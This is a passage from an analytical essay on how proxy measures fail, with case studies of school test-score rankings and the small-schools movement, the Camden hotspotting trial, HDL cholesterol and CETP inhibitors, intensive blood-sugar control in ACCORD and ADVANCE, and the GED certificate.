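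The average score in a single year is fairly reliable, though Kane and Staiger warn that much of this reliability may come from the families a school serves, which don't change much. States turned to gains and changes in scores because they seemed fairer to schools in poor areas, but luck affects these measures most. In a companion article of the same year, *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, Kane and Staiger used another method and estimated the temporary share of maths gains at 56 per cent for the smallest fifth of schools and 34 per cent for the largest.

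Testing more pupils would be of limited help, because the chance mix of pupils explains only about 15 per cent of the variance in gains among the smallest schools. Other one-off events explain just over 40 per cent.

North Carolina gave a banner and a financial award each year to the 25 elementary and middle schools with the largest gains. Between 1997 and 2000, 27.7 per cent of the smallest tenth of elementary schools won at least once, compared with 1.2 per cent of the largest tenth. The two groups' average gains in maths weren't significantly different, but the variance among the small schools was more than four times as large. Ninety schools shared the 101 awards, and no school won all four years. The state also sent assistance teams to the schools with the worst results, and all but one of the elementary schools that received a team were among the smallest 40 per cent.

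High-scoring schools stayed ahead of the others, but by much less than their scores suggested. Kane therefore overstated the role of luck a little when he said in Education Week (2001) that "we're picking out lucky and unlucky schools".

### Shrinking a noisy average

The standard correction is to move each school's score towards the overall average, and to move it further when the score is noisier:

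estimate = overall average + *r* × (school's score − overall average),

where *r* is the lasting share of the variance. Wainer calls this Kelley's equation. With *r* = ½, it is the rule from the selection model, in which half of a high score was luck.

Suppose pupils at a small school gained 0.30 more than the state average and those at a large school gained 0.20 more. Among the smallest schools, 57.5 per cent of the variance in gains is temporary, so *r* is 0.425 and the estimated lasting lead is 0.425 × 0.30 = 0.13. Among the largest schools, *r* is 0.714 and the estimate is 0.714 × 0.20 = 0.14. The small school would get the banner even though the large school's estimated lasting lead is slightly larger.

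When some schools' scores are noisier than others', the school with the highest score may not be the best choice on average, although it was in the selection model. Stricter selection also picks a larger share of noisy schools. The effect is modest with North Carolina's figures. In a hypothetical state with equal numbers of these small and large schools, and bell curves throughout, schools scoring 0.30 above average would keep about 50 per cent of their lead. Schools scoring 0.50 above average would keep about 43 per cent, because nearly all of them would be small, but their lasting lead would still be larger, at 0.22 against 0.15.

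Kane and Staiger tested a fuller version of the correction, which also uses earlier years and other subjects. Using only data up to 1997, they picked the top tenth of schools for fifth-grade maths gains, once by raw scores and once by corrected scores. The 90 schools with the highest raw scores led the rest by 0.453 in 1997 and by 0.115 in 1999. The 90 schools with the highest corrected scores had a predicted lead of 0.180 in 1999 and an actual lead of 0.160.

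The two lists had 65 schools in common. The 25 schools that qualified only on their raw scores were about average in 1999. The 25 that qualified only on their corrected scores were 0.124 above average, so the state would have done better to honour them instead.

### Luck or coaching

These results all look like regressional failure. High scorers scored lower when measured again, by roughly the amount expected from noise, but they stayed ahead of the rest. There was no sign of a reversal at the top, although the top tenth of schools is not a very extreme selection.

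Still, the second measurement was the same state test two years later, so it wouldn't reveal whether a school had coached its pupils for that test in both years. A better check is the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test given to a sample of pupils. According to Kane and Staiger, North Carolina's gains were similar on the state and federal tests. In Kentucky, however, fourth-grade maths gains were four times as large on the test used to judge schools as on the federal test. More than half of Kentucky teachers said familiarity with the state's test had been important in raising scores, while only 16 per cent said broad improvements in knowledge and skills had been important.

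Kentucky's inflated gains are mainly a causal failure, though Kane and Staiger note that the two tests also covered somewhat different skills, which may explain part of the gap. The North Carolina comparison is reassuring about the state as a whole, but it can't rule out coaching at individual award-winning schools.

Even a lasting lead on a good test may not be caused by the school, because some schools attract pupils who would have improved quickly anywhere. Lotteries can separate the school's effect from its intake. When a popular school has too few places and draws names at random, the winners and losers are alike on average, so a later difference between them comes from the schools they attended. David Deming (2014), in *Using School Choice Lotteries to Test Measures of School Effectiveness*, used such lotteries to check statistical estimates of how much individual schools raise test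 scores. When the estimates took account of pupils' earlier scores and drew on at least two years of data, he couldn't reject the hypothesis that they were unbiased. This doesn't prove they were, but it suggests that the differences that remain after luck is averaged out contain real information about schools.

### The small-schools movement

In the late 1990s the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation began to support small schools across the United States, and several other foundations and the federal government joined it. Cities including New York, Chicago and Seattle began splitting large schools or opening small ones. Wainer argues that the movement spent more than a billion dollars because of a statistical mistake. He says people concluded that pupils learn more in small schools because these were so common among the top scorers, and overlooked how common they were among the bottom scorers.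 He attributes both patterns to de Moivre's equation, which implies that average scores vary more among small schools than among large ones.

The statistical point is sound, but Wainer has less support for his claim about motives. He acknowledges that people claimed many advantages for small schools and that he examines only one. The foundation later said it had expected smaller schools to raise graduation and college readiness, as quoted in Chalkbeat's *New York City's experiment with small high schools* (2019). It could have hoped for that without seeing a ranking of test scores. High rankings probably made the idea more persuasive, but nobody has shown that they caused the movement.

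In Pennsylvania's eleventh grade, pupils at larger schools did better on average. Wainer suggests that a very small high school can't offer as many courses or specialist teachers. In 2005 the foundation announced that it was moving away from breaking up large high schools.

New York then had much better results than this history would suggest. Between 2002 and 2008 the city created more than 100 small high schools, each with about 100 pupils per grade, to replace large schools that had graduated fewer than 45 per cent of their pupils. Many of the new schools had more applicants than places, and the admissions system filled the places by lottery. Bloom and Unterman, in *Can Small High Schools of Choice Improve Educational Prospects for Disadvantaged Students?*, followed 12,130 participants and found that the small schools raised the graduation rate by 9.5 percentage points without costing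 more to run each year. Chalkbeat reported a rate of 74.6 per cent at the small schools, against 65.1 per cent for applicants who weren't admitted.

The noise in small averages can't explain this result, because Bloom and Unterman compared thousands of pupils assigned to different schools by chance and didn't pick out the small schools with the best scores. They also didn't make the small schools look better by comparing them with the failing schools they had replaced. According to their policy brief, *Sustained Positive Effects on Graduation Rates*, the losing applicants went to over 200 other high schools of many kinds.

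*Long-Term Findings Show New York City’s Small High Schools Boost Postsecondary Enrollment* (2026), the latest follow-up from MDRC, the research firm that runs the study, covers 16,000 pupils who started high school between 2005 and 2008. Attending a small school raised immediate enrolment in college or other further study by 9.5 percentage points and completion of a four-year degree by 2.5 points. It had no effect on employment or earnings six years after the pupils were due to finish school, though MDRC thinks it may be too early to tell because many were still studying. The Gates Foundation helped pay for the schools and the study, but researchers have much less room to favour a funder when a lottery determines the comparison group than when they choose it themselves.

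The lotteries can't isolate the effect of size. Teams had to compete for permission to open these schools, and the schools received start-up money and help with hiring. They also emphasized demanding work and close relationships between teachers and pupils. Splitting an existing school in five provides none of this. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2017), which rates evidence on social programmes, put New York's schools just below its top tier because nobody had repeated the result elsewhere.

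Wainer and MDRC don't really contradict each other. Wainer showed that a list of top schools is poor evidence for making schools smaller, while MDRC has good evidence that one set of small schools helped its pupils. A government that wants to know whether small schools help should look at the lotteries rather than the rankings.

### The Camden patients

The Camden Coalition of Healthcare Providers in Camden, New Jersey, used daily hospital data to find patients who were admitted very often. This approach, known as hotspotting, targets the patients who account for half of American health spending. For about 90 days after patients left hospital, nurses, social workers and community health workers visited them, coordinated their care and connected them with social services. The programme attracted national attention, and other cities copied it.

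The Coalition's founder, Jeffrey Brenner, invited outside researchers to test the programme, a step that Tradeoffs, a health policy news outlet, describes as unusual. In *Health Care Hotspotting*, Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020) enrolled 800 hospital patients with complex medical and social problems and at least one other admission in the previous six months. They randomly assigned 399 to the programme and 401 to usual care. Within 180 days of discharge, 62.3 per cent of the programme group were back in hospital, against 61.7 per cent of the usual-care group. The adjusted difference was 0.82 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −5.97 to 7.61). The trial therefore rules out a large reduction in readmissions, but not one of about five points.

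The share of the programme's patients admitted to hospital fell by 38 percentage points between the six months before enrolment and the six months after, but it fell by about the same amount in the control group. Without that group, the programme would have looked very successful. The entry rules required every patient to have had an admission in the first period, so the rate started at 100 per cent and could only stay there or fall.

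A rate can fall this far even if nobody's health changes. In an invented example, a city has 1,000 people with an 80 per cent chance of a hospital stay in any half-year and 2,000 people with a 15 per cent chance. A programme enrols everyone admitted in one half-year, on average 800 people from the first group and 300 from the second. In the next half-year, on average 640 from the first group and 45 from the second are admitted again, or 62 per cent of the 1,100. Some real patients do recover, but selection alone is enough to make the programme appear successful.

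Regressional failure fits the Camden case well. Recent admissions are a proxy for how much hospital care a person will go on needing, and choosing patients with many admissions also chose patients who were having a bad spell. The proxy was still informative, since over three fifths of the patients returned within six months. The control group shows how large the shortfall from selection was, and that shortfall accounts for the whole decline among patients in the programme. There was also no sign of a reversal at the extreme, but the trial included only frequent patients, so it can't show how the programme would work for people with fewer admissions.

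Yang, Wiest and colleagues, some of whom work for the Coalition, dispute the conclusion that the programme did nothing. In *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* (2023), they reanalysed data on 782 of the participants and found that greater participation went with lower readmission rates at 30 and 90 days and with fewer readmissions at 30 and 180 days. This analysis is weaker than the original comparison because the trial randomised who was offered the programme but not how fully they took part. Patients who keep appointments may have steadier lives and better prospects to begin with, so the result depends on how well the analysis adjusts for those differences.

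The programme may also have achieved little because patients often did not receive the planned care. The systematic review *Effectiveness of Social Needs Screening and Interventions in Clinical Settings* reports that 95 per cent of patients engaged with the programme, but the team managed the intended home visit and doctor's appointment less than 30 per cent of the time. Many patients had no stable housing or telephone, and doctors had few free appointments, so a better-resourced programme might achieve more.

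Researchers in the Netherlands have since designed a trial to account for this statistical problem. Under the protocol, *Hotspotters Project* (2025), groups of patients start a 12-month programme at staggered dates, after two to eight months of ordinary care. The researchers expect patients' use of care to fall during the wait, and the design lets them avoid crediting the programme with that decline.

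### What the errors cost

These errors mostly led people to expect too much and to waste effort. A school that copies another whose high scores were due to luck may change its teaching for no reason. Kane and Staiger describe a newspaper article that credited new policies for the gains in Provincetown, Massachusetts's most improved district, where only 26 tenth-graders had taken the test. In Camden, the programme probably used staff time and money that might have helped the same patients in another way. The trial found no evidence that the programme harmed anyone, but it couldn't show whether patients' lives became freer in ways that readmissions don't measure, although the systematic review notes that they were no more likely to be receiving government benefits.

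Noise can do more damage when a rule attaches consequences to it. Early versions of the No Child Left Behind Act, a federal school law of 2001, would have penalized any school whose scores didn't rise every year. North Carolina was improving faster than most states, yet over 98 per cent of its schools would have failed because they hadn't raised both maths and reading scores five years in a row. Congress rewrote the provision after seeing an analysis of this kind.

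California adopted a rule that made its school awards depend more on chance. A school could win only if each sizeable racial, ethnic or disadvantaged group improved enough, along with the school as a whole, so each additional group made it more likely that a school would miss out through random variation in scores. Among the smallest schools, 82 per cent of those with one such group won, against 47 per cent of those with four or more, though the latter had improved slightly more. Kane and Staiger estimated that the rule reduced the award money going to schools attended by black pupils by about 7 per cent. It also gave districts a reason to segregate, though they don't report that any district did so. The rule was meant to make schools pay attention to minority pupils, but under a similar rule in Texas, Kane and Staiger found that those pupils' scores had risen no faster in schools where their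 group counted separately.

A few cases suggest that pupils directly lost freedom. When Mountlake Terrace High School near Seattle split into five schools with a Gates grant, pupils complained that their new school had only one English teacher and one maths teacher, which presumably left them fewer courses to choose from. In New York in 1999, a test publisher made an error in converting one year's scores to another's scale, and the city wrongly sent 9,000 pupils to summer school. The error was systematic rather than due to chance in a small sample, but it affected the pupils' summers only because the city used a cut-off score to decide who had to attend.

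## Blood sugar and cholesterol as measures of health

Doctors can't wait ten years to see whether a treatment keeps a patient alive, so they often watch a blood reading instead. Researchers call such a reading a surrogate endpoint when they use it in place of survival or living without disease. A trial can show that a drug changes cholesterol with a few hundred patients in a few weeks, while showing that it prevents heart attacks can take thousands of patients and several years.

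A surrogate is reliable only if treatments that change it also change the health outcome by roughly the expected amount. A correlation among untreated people can't establish this, because a drug may change the reading without changing the outcome, which is a causal failure. Medical researchers, unlike those in most fields that rely on indicators, can test for this by randomising thousands of people to a treatment and counting the deaths.

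### HDL cholesterol and torcetrapib

Particles in the blood carry cholesterol. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) deposits it in artery walls, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL) can carry some of it away. LDL has a good record as a surrogate for coronary risk. According to *Randomized Evaluation of the Effects of Anacetrapib through Lipid-modification (REVEAL)*, the design paper for a later trial, lowering LDL by about 40 mg/dL for four or five years cuts coronary events by about a fifth, and larger reductions prevent more.

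HDL looked like a natural next target. In observational studies, people whose HDL was one standard deviation higher had 38 per cent lower odds of a heart attack. The drug torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that exchanges fats between HDL and the particles that clog arteries, so more cholesterol stays in HDL.

The ILLUMINATE trial, published in 2007, randomised 15,067 patients at high cardiovascular risk. Half took torcetrapib with atorvastatin, a standard LDL-lowering drug, and half took atorvastatin alone. After a year, HDL in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72.1 per cent and LDL had fallen by 24.9 per cent. The review *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* reports that HDL rose from 49 to 83 mg/dL. By both measures, these patients appeared much safer.

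More patients died in the group taking the drug than in the comparison group. The hazard ratio, which is the rate of an event in the drug group divided by the rate in the comparison group, was 1.25 for major cardiovascular events (95 per cent confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44) and 1.58 for death from any cause (1.14 to 2.19). The trial ended early, in December 2006, after a median of 550 days. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* gives the absolute increases as 1.2 percentage points for cardiovascular events and 0.4 points for deaths, or about one extra death for every 250 patients on the drug.

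Regressional failure can't explain this, since noise alone would shrink the benefit without turning it into harm.

### A bad drug or a bad target

Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg. It increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt, and lowered potassium in the blood. If these effects caused the deaths, raising HDL with a different drug could still be a good idea. Rader (2007) thought the changes in aldosterone and blood pressure had probably contributed to the cardiovascular risk.

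There is decent evidence for such a side effect. Torcetrapib raises blood pressure even in rats, which have no CETP, so that effect can't come from blocking it. Among patients on the drug, those with larger falls in potassium or larger rises in bicarbonate had a higher risk of death. But the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients with larger rises in blood pressure had lower mortality. Blood pressure alone is therefore a poor explanation for the deaths, and the trial's investigators couldn't rule out harm from blocking CETP itself.

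*High-Density Lipoprotein*, a sceptical review, argues that side effects were unlikely to be the cause. It calculates that the rise in HDL should have reduced deaths by 75 per cent and the fall in LDL by another 25 per cent, so side effects would have had to increase deaths by about 125 per cent to produce the observed 25 per cent increase. This calculation is shaky because it assumes that each percentage point of HDL removes a percentage point of mortality, and because the 25 per cent increase was in cardiovascular events, not deaths. But the review is right that a side effect, if it was the cause, must have cancelled the expected benefit as well as done the harm.

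Dalcetrapib, a drug of the same class, offers a cleaner test because it doesn't raise blood pressure and barely changes LDL. The 2024 meta-analysis *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibitors and Cardiovascular Outcomes* reports that in the drug's main trial HDL rose by up to 40 per cent, without a significant effect on cardiovascular events. Niacin, an older and unrelated treatment, raises HDL by 14 to 20 per cent, but adding it to a statin didn't reduce cardiovascular events either and caused serious side effects.

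### People who inherit high HDL

Mendelian randomization is a way to test whether HDL protects the heart without using a drug. People inherit gene variants more or less at random, so those who carry a variant that raises HDL should resemble everyone else in diet, exercise and income. If HDL protects the heart, the carriers should have fewer heart attacks.

Benjamin Voight and colleagues applied it to HDL in 2012. They first studied a variant of the gene LIPG carried by about 2.6 per cent of people. *Dysfunctional High-Density Lipoprotein* reports that the variant raises HDL by about 0.29 standard deviations without changing LDL. They compared 20,913 people who had had a heart attack with 95,407 who hadn't, according to *High HDL-Cholesterol Paradox*. They then combined 14 common variants into a score and tested it on a further set of cases and controls. The table shows the expected and actual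 results, taken from the commentary *CANHEART*, as odds ratios for a heart attack, where a value below 1 means less risk.

| Inherited difference | Expected from observational studies | Found (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| LIPG variant (slightly higher HDL) | 0.87 | 0.99 (0.88 to 1.11) |
| HDL one standard deviation higher, from the 14-variant score | 0.62 | 0.93 (0.68 to 1.26) |
| LDL one standard deviation higher, from a similar score | 1.54 | 2.13 (1.69 to 2.69) |

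The same method detected no effect for HDL but a large one for LDL, so it can detect a cause when there is one. But the first HDL interval only just excludes the expected value, and the second is consistent with a reduction in risk of nearly a third. The results are good evidence that HDL doesn't protect people as much as the observational studies implied, but they don't rule out a smaller benefit.

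*HDL Is Not Dead Yet* acknowledges that other genes give mixed results. People with a damaged copy of ABCA1 have low HDL but no extra heart disease, and carriers of a rare SCARB1 variant have high HDL and more heart disease. Two common variants that reduce CETP activity are associated with higher HDL and less heart disease, but lowering CETP activity can also lower LDL, as torcetrapib did, which weakens this finding as support for HDL.

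Genetic evidence can also overstate how well a treatment will work. Genetic studies had long suggested that lipoprotein(a), another cholesterol-carrying particle, causes heart disease. Yet Campbell (2026) reports in *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray* that pelacarsen, a drug that lowers it, didn't significantly reduce cardiovascular events in a trial of 8,323 patients. One possible reason is that a gene acts from birth, while a drug acts only from late middle age. This result should make people more careful about targets with genetic support, but it does little to strengthen the case for HDL, which never had that support.

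These results point to a causal failure. HDL was well inside the ordinary range in the LIPG carriers and in most people on niacin, but neither group had the expected protection. An extremal failure would have appeared only at unusually high levels. HDL may also fail in that way, since people with exceptionally high levels seem to have more disease, but the link had already failed when HDL was raised only modestly. The most likely explanation is that high HDL accompanies other things that protect the heart, such as low levels of harmful fats, and raising HDL with a drug doesn't produce them.

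### Anacetrapib and obicetrapib

Anacetrapib, another CETP inhibitor, had a better outcome. The REVEAL trial, which reported in 2017, gave the drug or a placebo to about 30,000 patients who were already taking a statin. Anacetrapib roughly doubled HDL, and patients taking it had 9 per cent fewer major coronary events than those on placebo, although deaths weren't significantly lower. Someone who still thought that raising HDL protects the heart might take this result as support.

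But anacetrapib also lowered the cholesterol in particles other than HDL, mostly LDL, by 17 mg/dL. If each reduction of 40 mg/dL prevents a fifth of coronary events, a reduction of 17 mg/dL should prevent 1 − 0.8^(17/40), or about 9 per cent. This reduction is therefore enough to account for the whole benefit without any contribution from the doubling of HDL.

The newest drug of the class, obicetrapib, is being sold for its effect on LDL. In July 2026 the European Medicines Agency's *Summary of opinion (initial authorisation) Ubeslo* (2026) recommended it for people with high cholesterol. European Biotechnology's *CHMP backs first CETP inhibitor after two decades of failure* notes that no regulator had backed a CETP inhibitor before. The European Commission approved the drug that September. As a condition of approval, the company must supply more evidence of efficacy, including the final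 results of PREVAIL, a large outcomes trial, according to secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide* (2026), an automated summary of a company filing.

PREVAIL has about 10,000 patients, and its safety board expects to see interim results in early 2027. The company's own figures, reported in MarketBeat's *NewAmsterdam Pharma Maps Obicetrapib Strategy as PREVAIL Interim Nears*, are a fall in LDL of just over 40 per cent and, in an earlier trial, 21 per cent fewer cardiovascular events over a year. European patients can again get a CETP inhibitor on the basis of a surrogate. LDL is a much better surrogate than HDL, but it also improved under torcetrapib, and a fall in LDL can't show what else a drug does.

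### Blood sugar and the ACCORD trial

The standard measure of long-term blood sugar is HbA1c, the percentage of a person's haemoglobin that has glucose attached. It reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. People with type 2 diabetes have high values, and the higher the value, the more likely they are to go blind, develop kidney failure or die of heart disease.

The best-known estimates of this gradient come from the UK Prospective Diabetes Study (UKPDS). Its investigators estimated that each percentage point lower in HbA1c was associated with 14 per cent fewer heart attacks, 12 per cent fewer strokes and 14 per cent fewer deaths (Landman, van Hateren and colleagues, 2010). Risk was lowest among people below 6 per cent, and *The glucose triad and its role in comprehensive glycaemic control* describes how this encouraged doctors to think "the lower, the better".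 The estimates came from comparing patients with different readings. UKPDS also randomised patients to tighter or looser control. Tighter control reduced diabetes complications as a group, but had no significant effect on cardiovascular events or deaths during the trial.

*Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) reports the ACCORD trial, which randomised 10,251 patients in the United States and Canada who had type 2 diabetes and either heart disease or a high risk of it. Their median HbA1c was 8.1 per cent at the start. Doctors aimed to bring it below 6.0 per cent in one group and to between 7.0 and 7.9 per cent in the other, using whatever drugs each patient needed. Within a year the medians had settled at 6.4 and 7.5 per cent.

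After an average of 3.5 years, 257 patients in the intensive group had died, against 203 in the standard group (hazard ratio 1.22, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). That was one extra death for every 95 patients treated intensively. HbA1c was 1.1 points lower in the intensive group, so the UKPDS gradient would have predicted roughly 172 deaths there, about 15 per cent fewer than in the standard group. In January 2008 the trial's safety committee recommended ending the intensive treatment, 17 months ahead of schedule, and doctors moved those patients to the standard target.

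The intensive group had significantly fewer nonfatal heart attacks (3.6 per cent of patients against 4.6), although more of its patients died of cardiovascular causes (2.6 per cent against 1.8).

*Intensive Blood Glucose Control and Vascular Outcomes* (ADVANCE Collaborative Group, 2008), published in the same month, reported a second large trial, ADVANCE, which randomised 11,140 patients in 20 countries. Intensive treatment lowered HbA1c to almost the same level as in ACCORD, without any increase in deaths.

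| | ACCORD, intensive | ACCORD, standard | ADVANCE, intensive | ADVANCE, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target HbA1c | below 6.0% | 7.0–7.9% | 6.5% or less | local guidelines |
| HbA1c at the start | 8.1% | 8.1% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| HbA1c reached | 6.4% | 7.5% | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| Patients who died | 5.0% | 4.0% | 8.9% | 9.6% |
| Length of follow-up | 3.5 years | 3.5 years | 5 years | 5 years |

*HbA1c values are medians for ACCORD and means for ADVANCE.*

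### Who died in ACCORD

The failure in ACCORD appears at first to be extremal, but it could also be causal. If it was extremal, very low blood sugar is itself dangerous for these patients, and the extra deaths should be among those who reached low readings. If it was causal, the harm came from how doctors lowered the readings, such as the drugs, the doses or the pace. The extra deaths could then be among any of the patients, including those who took all the drugs and whose readings hardly moved.

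Riddle, Ambrosius and colleagues (2010), in *Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality*, re-examined the ACCORD data to see which patients had died. They calculated each patient's average HbA1c during treatment and adjusted for characteristics such as health at the start. In the intensive group, the risk of death rose steadily as average HbA1c went from 6 to 9 per cent, by 66 per cent for each percentage point. Intensive treatment seemed more dangerous than standard treatment only for patients whose average stayed above 7 per cent. Intensively treated patients whose HbA1c fell by a moderate or large amount in the first year died at about the same rate as patients on standard treatment. The risk was higher among those whose HbA1c fell little or not at all.

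This is the opposite of what the extremal account predicts. Riddle and colleagues concluded that low HbA1c was unlikely to be the main cause of the extra deaths, and that something associated with persistently high HbA1c was a more likely cause. On this view, the patients at greatest risk were those whose programme aimed for 6 per cent but whose HbA1c stayed at 8 per cent while their doctors kept adding drugs.

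The analysis is weaker evidence than the trial, because randomisation decided each patient's target but not the reading they reached. Patients who stayed above 7 per cent on intensive treatment either had diabetes that resisted it or didn't take their drugs. Most patients on standard treatment were above 7 per cent because their target was above 7 per cent. Comparing the two groups therefore means comparing hard-to-treat patients with typical ones.

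Comparing death rates by blood sugar reading could mislead badly, as an invented example shows. Suppose 60 per cent of patients respond easily to treatment and 40 per cent don't. Under standard treatment, everyone's reading stays above 7 per cent, and 2 per cent of the easy patients and 6 per cent of the difficult ones die, or 3.6 per cent overall. Intensive treatment brings the easy patients' readings below 7 per cent but raises their death rate to 3 per cent. It has no effect on the difficult patients, so the overall death rate rises to 4.2 per cent. Among patients with readings above 7 per cent, a researcher would find a death rate of 6 per cent on intensive treatment and 3.6 per cent on standard treatment. Among those with readings below 7 per cent, the rate would be only 3 per cent. Low readings would look safe, even though all the extra deaths were among patients who had them.

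Riddle and colleagues' adjustments should remove some of this bias, but only for differences that ACCORD recorded. They warned that they had planned the analysis after the trial and that many events during treatment could have influenced the results.

ADVANCE provides a better reason to doubt the extremal account, because its evidence doesn't depend on sorting patients by how well they responded. Randomisation to an average of 6.5 per cent produced no extra deaths, and the confidence interval for the hazard ratio (0.83 to 1.06) rules out an increase of more than about 6 per cent. If 6.4 per cent were lethal in itself, 6.5 per cent should do some harm too. ACCORD's patients started with higher readings, but ADVANCE found no sign of harm even among its patients who started at about the same level.

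The trials also lowered blood sugar differently. In ACCORD, doctors cut the intensive group's HbA1c by about 1.4 points in the first four months and changed a patient's drugs or doses 4.4 times a year, compared with 2.0 times in the standard group. In ADVANCE, doctors based treatment on one drug, gliclazide, added others step by step, and lowered HbA1c by only about one point in total. Together, the two trials suggest a causal failure, in which the damage came from how doctors lowered the reading rather than from how low it went.

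Nobody has identified what caused the harm. Severe low blood sugar was three times as common on intensive treatment, which made it the obvious possible cause. But Diabetes on the Net's *ACCORD more data more debate* reports that it was more common among patients with higher HbA1c, and that patients who had such an episode were less likely to die afterwards if they were in the intensive group. Gerstein and colleagues also looked at individual drugs and weight gain and found no explanation.

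Chance may also explain ACCORD's extra deaths. The confidence intervals of ADVANCE and ACCORD overlap slightly, so a small increase in deaths would fit both trials. ACCORD's result was only just significant (P = 0.04), and Gerstein and colleagues noted that with 15 secondary tests there was a 54 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The statistician John Lachin argued in 2010 that the extra deaths were a chance finding. A more recent reanalysis, *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, adjusts for patients who switched treatment and concludes that intensive treatment protected them, though this result relies on a statistical model of why patients switched. *Association between On-Treatment Haemoglobin A1c and All-Cause Mortality* reports that a third trial, in American veterans, found slightly more deaths with intensive treatment, but the difference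 was not significant. If chance explains ACCORD's extra deaths, there was no reversal, but the 15 per cent reduction predicted from the gradient still did not appear.

Both cases complicate the idea that proxies fail because they are optimized strongly. HDL failed under mild pressure, while LDL has kept its link to heart disease even as drugs push it lower and lower. Stronger pressure on HbA1c was associated with more deaths in ACCORD, but two trials that reached nearly the same HbA1c level had different results, so the level is a poor guide to how much pressure was on the patient. The number of drugs and the speed of the change may matter more, and a doctor could take both to an extreme while HbA1c stayed at 8 per cent.

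### The burden of a better reading

Survival and freedom from disease are functionings, and these trials measured them directly. Death ends every other functioning and every choice, so if intensive treatment caused extra deaths in ACCORD, it reduced people's freedom on any account of freedom. The trials give much less information about the freedom of the great majority who survived.

The ADVANCE and ACCORD trial reports do record the burden of intensive treatment on patients. In ADVANCE, intensive patients went to an average of 31 study visits over five years, compared with 11 for patients on standard treatment. By the end, 40.5 per cent of intensive patients had a prescription for insulin, compared with 24.1 per cent of standard patients, and only 47 per cent had avoided low blood sugar throughout, compared with 62 per cent. In ACCORD, intensive patients had a visit every two months with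 a phone call in between. They gained 3.5 kg in three years, compared with 0.4 kg for standard patients, and needed medical help for low blood sugar three times as often. People who fear an attack of low blood sugar may give up driving or living alone, and an HbA1c reading would not show that.

Intensive treatment in ADVANCE prevented one major vascular event for every 52 patients treated for five years. At 20 extra visits per patient, that is about 1,040 extra visits for each event prevented. Most of the benefit was in kidney disease, most clearly a reduction in the number of patients with a lot of protein in their urine, which is another surrogate. Fewer patients needed dialysis or died of kidney disease (0.4 per cent against 0.6 per cent), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

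Some patients would make that trade and others wouldn't, and under the capability approach it matters whether they get to decide. Two people can both have an HbA1c of 6.4 per cent, one because she weighed the visits and injections against the benefit to her kidneys and chose the treatment, the other because his clinic had a target to meet. The trials can't show how common the second situation is, because everyone in them had volunteered. ACCORD also excluded anyone unwilling to test their blood at home or inject insulin, so its figures leave out the people who would have minded the treatment most. About as many patients withdrew consent from the intensive group (84) as from the standard group (78), which suggests that the volunteers found the burden bearable. Both trials also assessed quality of life, but how patients feel under a treatment doesn't show whether they could have refused it.

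## The American high-school equivalency certificate

Americans who leave high school without a diploma can take the General Educational Development test (GED), which lasts about seven hours, and get a certificate that many people treat as equivalent to a diploma. Heckman, Humphries and Mader (2010), in *The GED*, a review of the research, report that almost 500,000 people passed in 2008, accounting for 12 per cent of that year's high-school credentials. The certificate raises the same kind of question as the drugs that raised HDL. People with diplomas tend to earn more than people without them, but someone who gets an equivalent by another route may not get whatever usually comes with the diploma.

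### From veterans to school leavers

The American Council on Education, an association of colleges and universities, introduced the test in 1942 for veterans who had joined the military before finishing high school. Colleges and high schools first used the scores to place veterans, but the test soon became a way to earn a credential. New York opened it to civilians in 1947, and by 1959 more civilians than veterans were taking it. In 1974 California became the last state to start offering a certificate for passing.

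The 2002 version of the test had five parts. People had to interpret workplace documents and newspaper articles, solve maths problems and write a short essay, with little need to recall facts. The test's designers set the pass mark by estimating how many pupils on course to graduate could reach it. Their first estimate was 80 per cent, although the original test was probably easier than that suggests, and people had a high chance of passing by guessing. After three increases in difficulty, the estimate was 60 per cent, so about two in five future graduates would have failed at their first attempt. A very low standard is therefore not the certificate's main problem.

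A pass mark based on future graduates doesn't account for the persistence they all shared. They had attended school for years, handed in work and put up with classes they disliked. The test didn't need to measure this in them, because reaching the final year already showed it. The test could also reasonably leave it out for veterans, since many had left school because of the war and a missing diploma was no sign that they lacked persistence. Heckman and colleagues describe the veterans as motivated and disciplined, whereas many later test takers wouldn't have qualified to join the military.

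### Knowledge, persistence or a signal

American high-school graduates earned 16.7 per cent more than dropouts in 1970 and 25.5 per cent more in 2000. Graduates may earn more because they know more. If that is the only reason, certificate holders should earn about as much as graduates with similar test scores. Another possible reason is that employers value persistence, reliability and other traits that also help people finish school, in which case holders should earn about as much as other dropouts of similar ability. The diploma could also be a signal that employers use to judge ability they can't see. If they use the certificate in the same way, getting one should raise a person's pay even if he learned nothing while preparing for it.

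Most test takers can't have learned much from preparing. The median test taker studied for 20 hours in 1980 and 30 hours in 1989, and a 2006 survey found a median of 25 hours among those who reported studying. The average high-school pupil spends about 1,080 hours in class each year. But the share of test takers who studied for more than 100 hours rose from 11.8 per cent to 24.2 per cent over the 1980s.

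Cameron and Heckman (1993), in *The Nonequivalence of High School Equivalents*, compared certificate holders with high-school graduates and other dropouts. They used a national survey that began in 1979 with people aged 14 to 21, and followed the men to age 28. Holders were statistically indistinguishable from dropouts without a certificate, with comparably poor wages, hours of work, unemployment and job tenure, whether or not the comparison adjusted for ability. Holders had stayed in school longer than other dropouts, and years of schooling accounted for any differences.

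In 2006 Heckman and Paul LaFontaine followed the same people to later ages. They adjusted for differences between people with and without jobs, and for scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which covered arithmetic, vocabulary and reading and which everyone in the survey had taken.

| Hourly wage compared with dropouts who had no certificate | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate holders | 1% lower | 1.7% higher |
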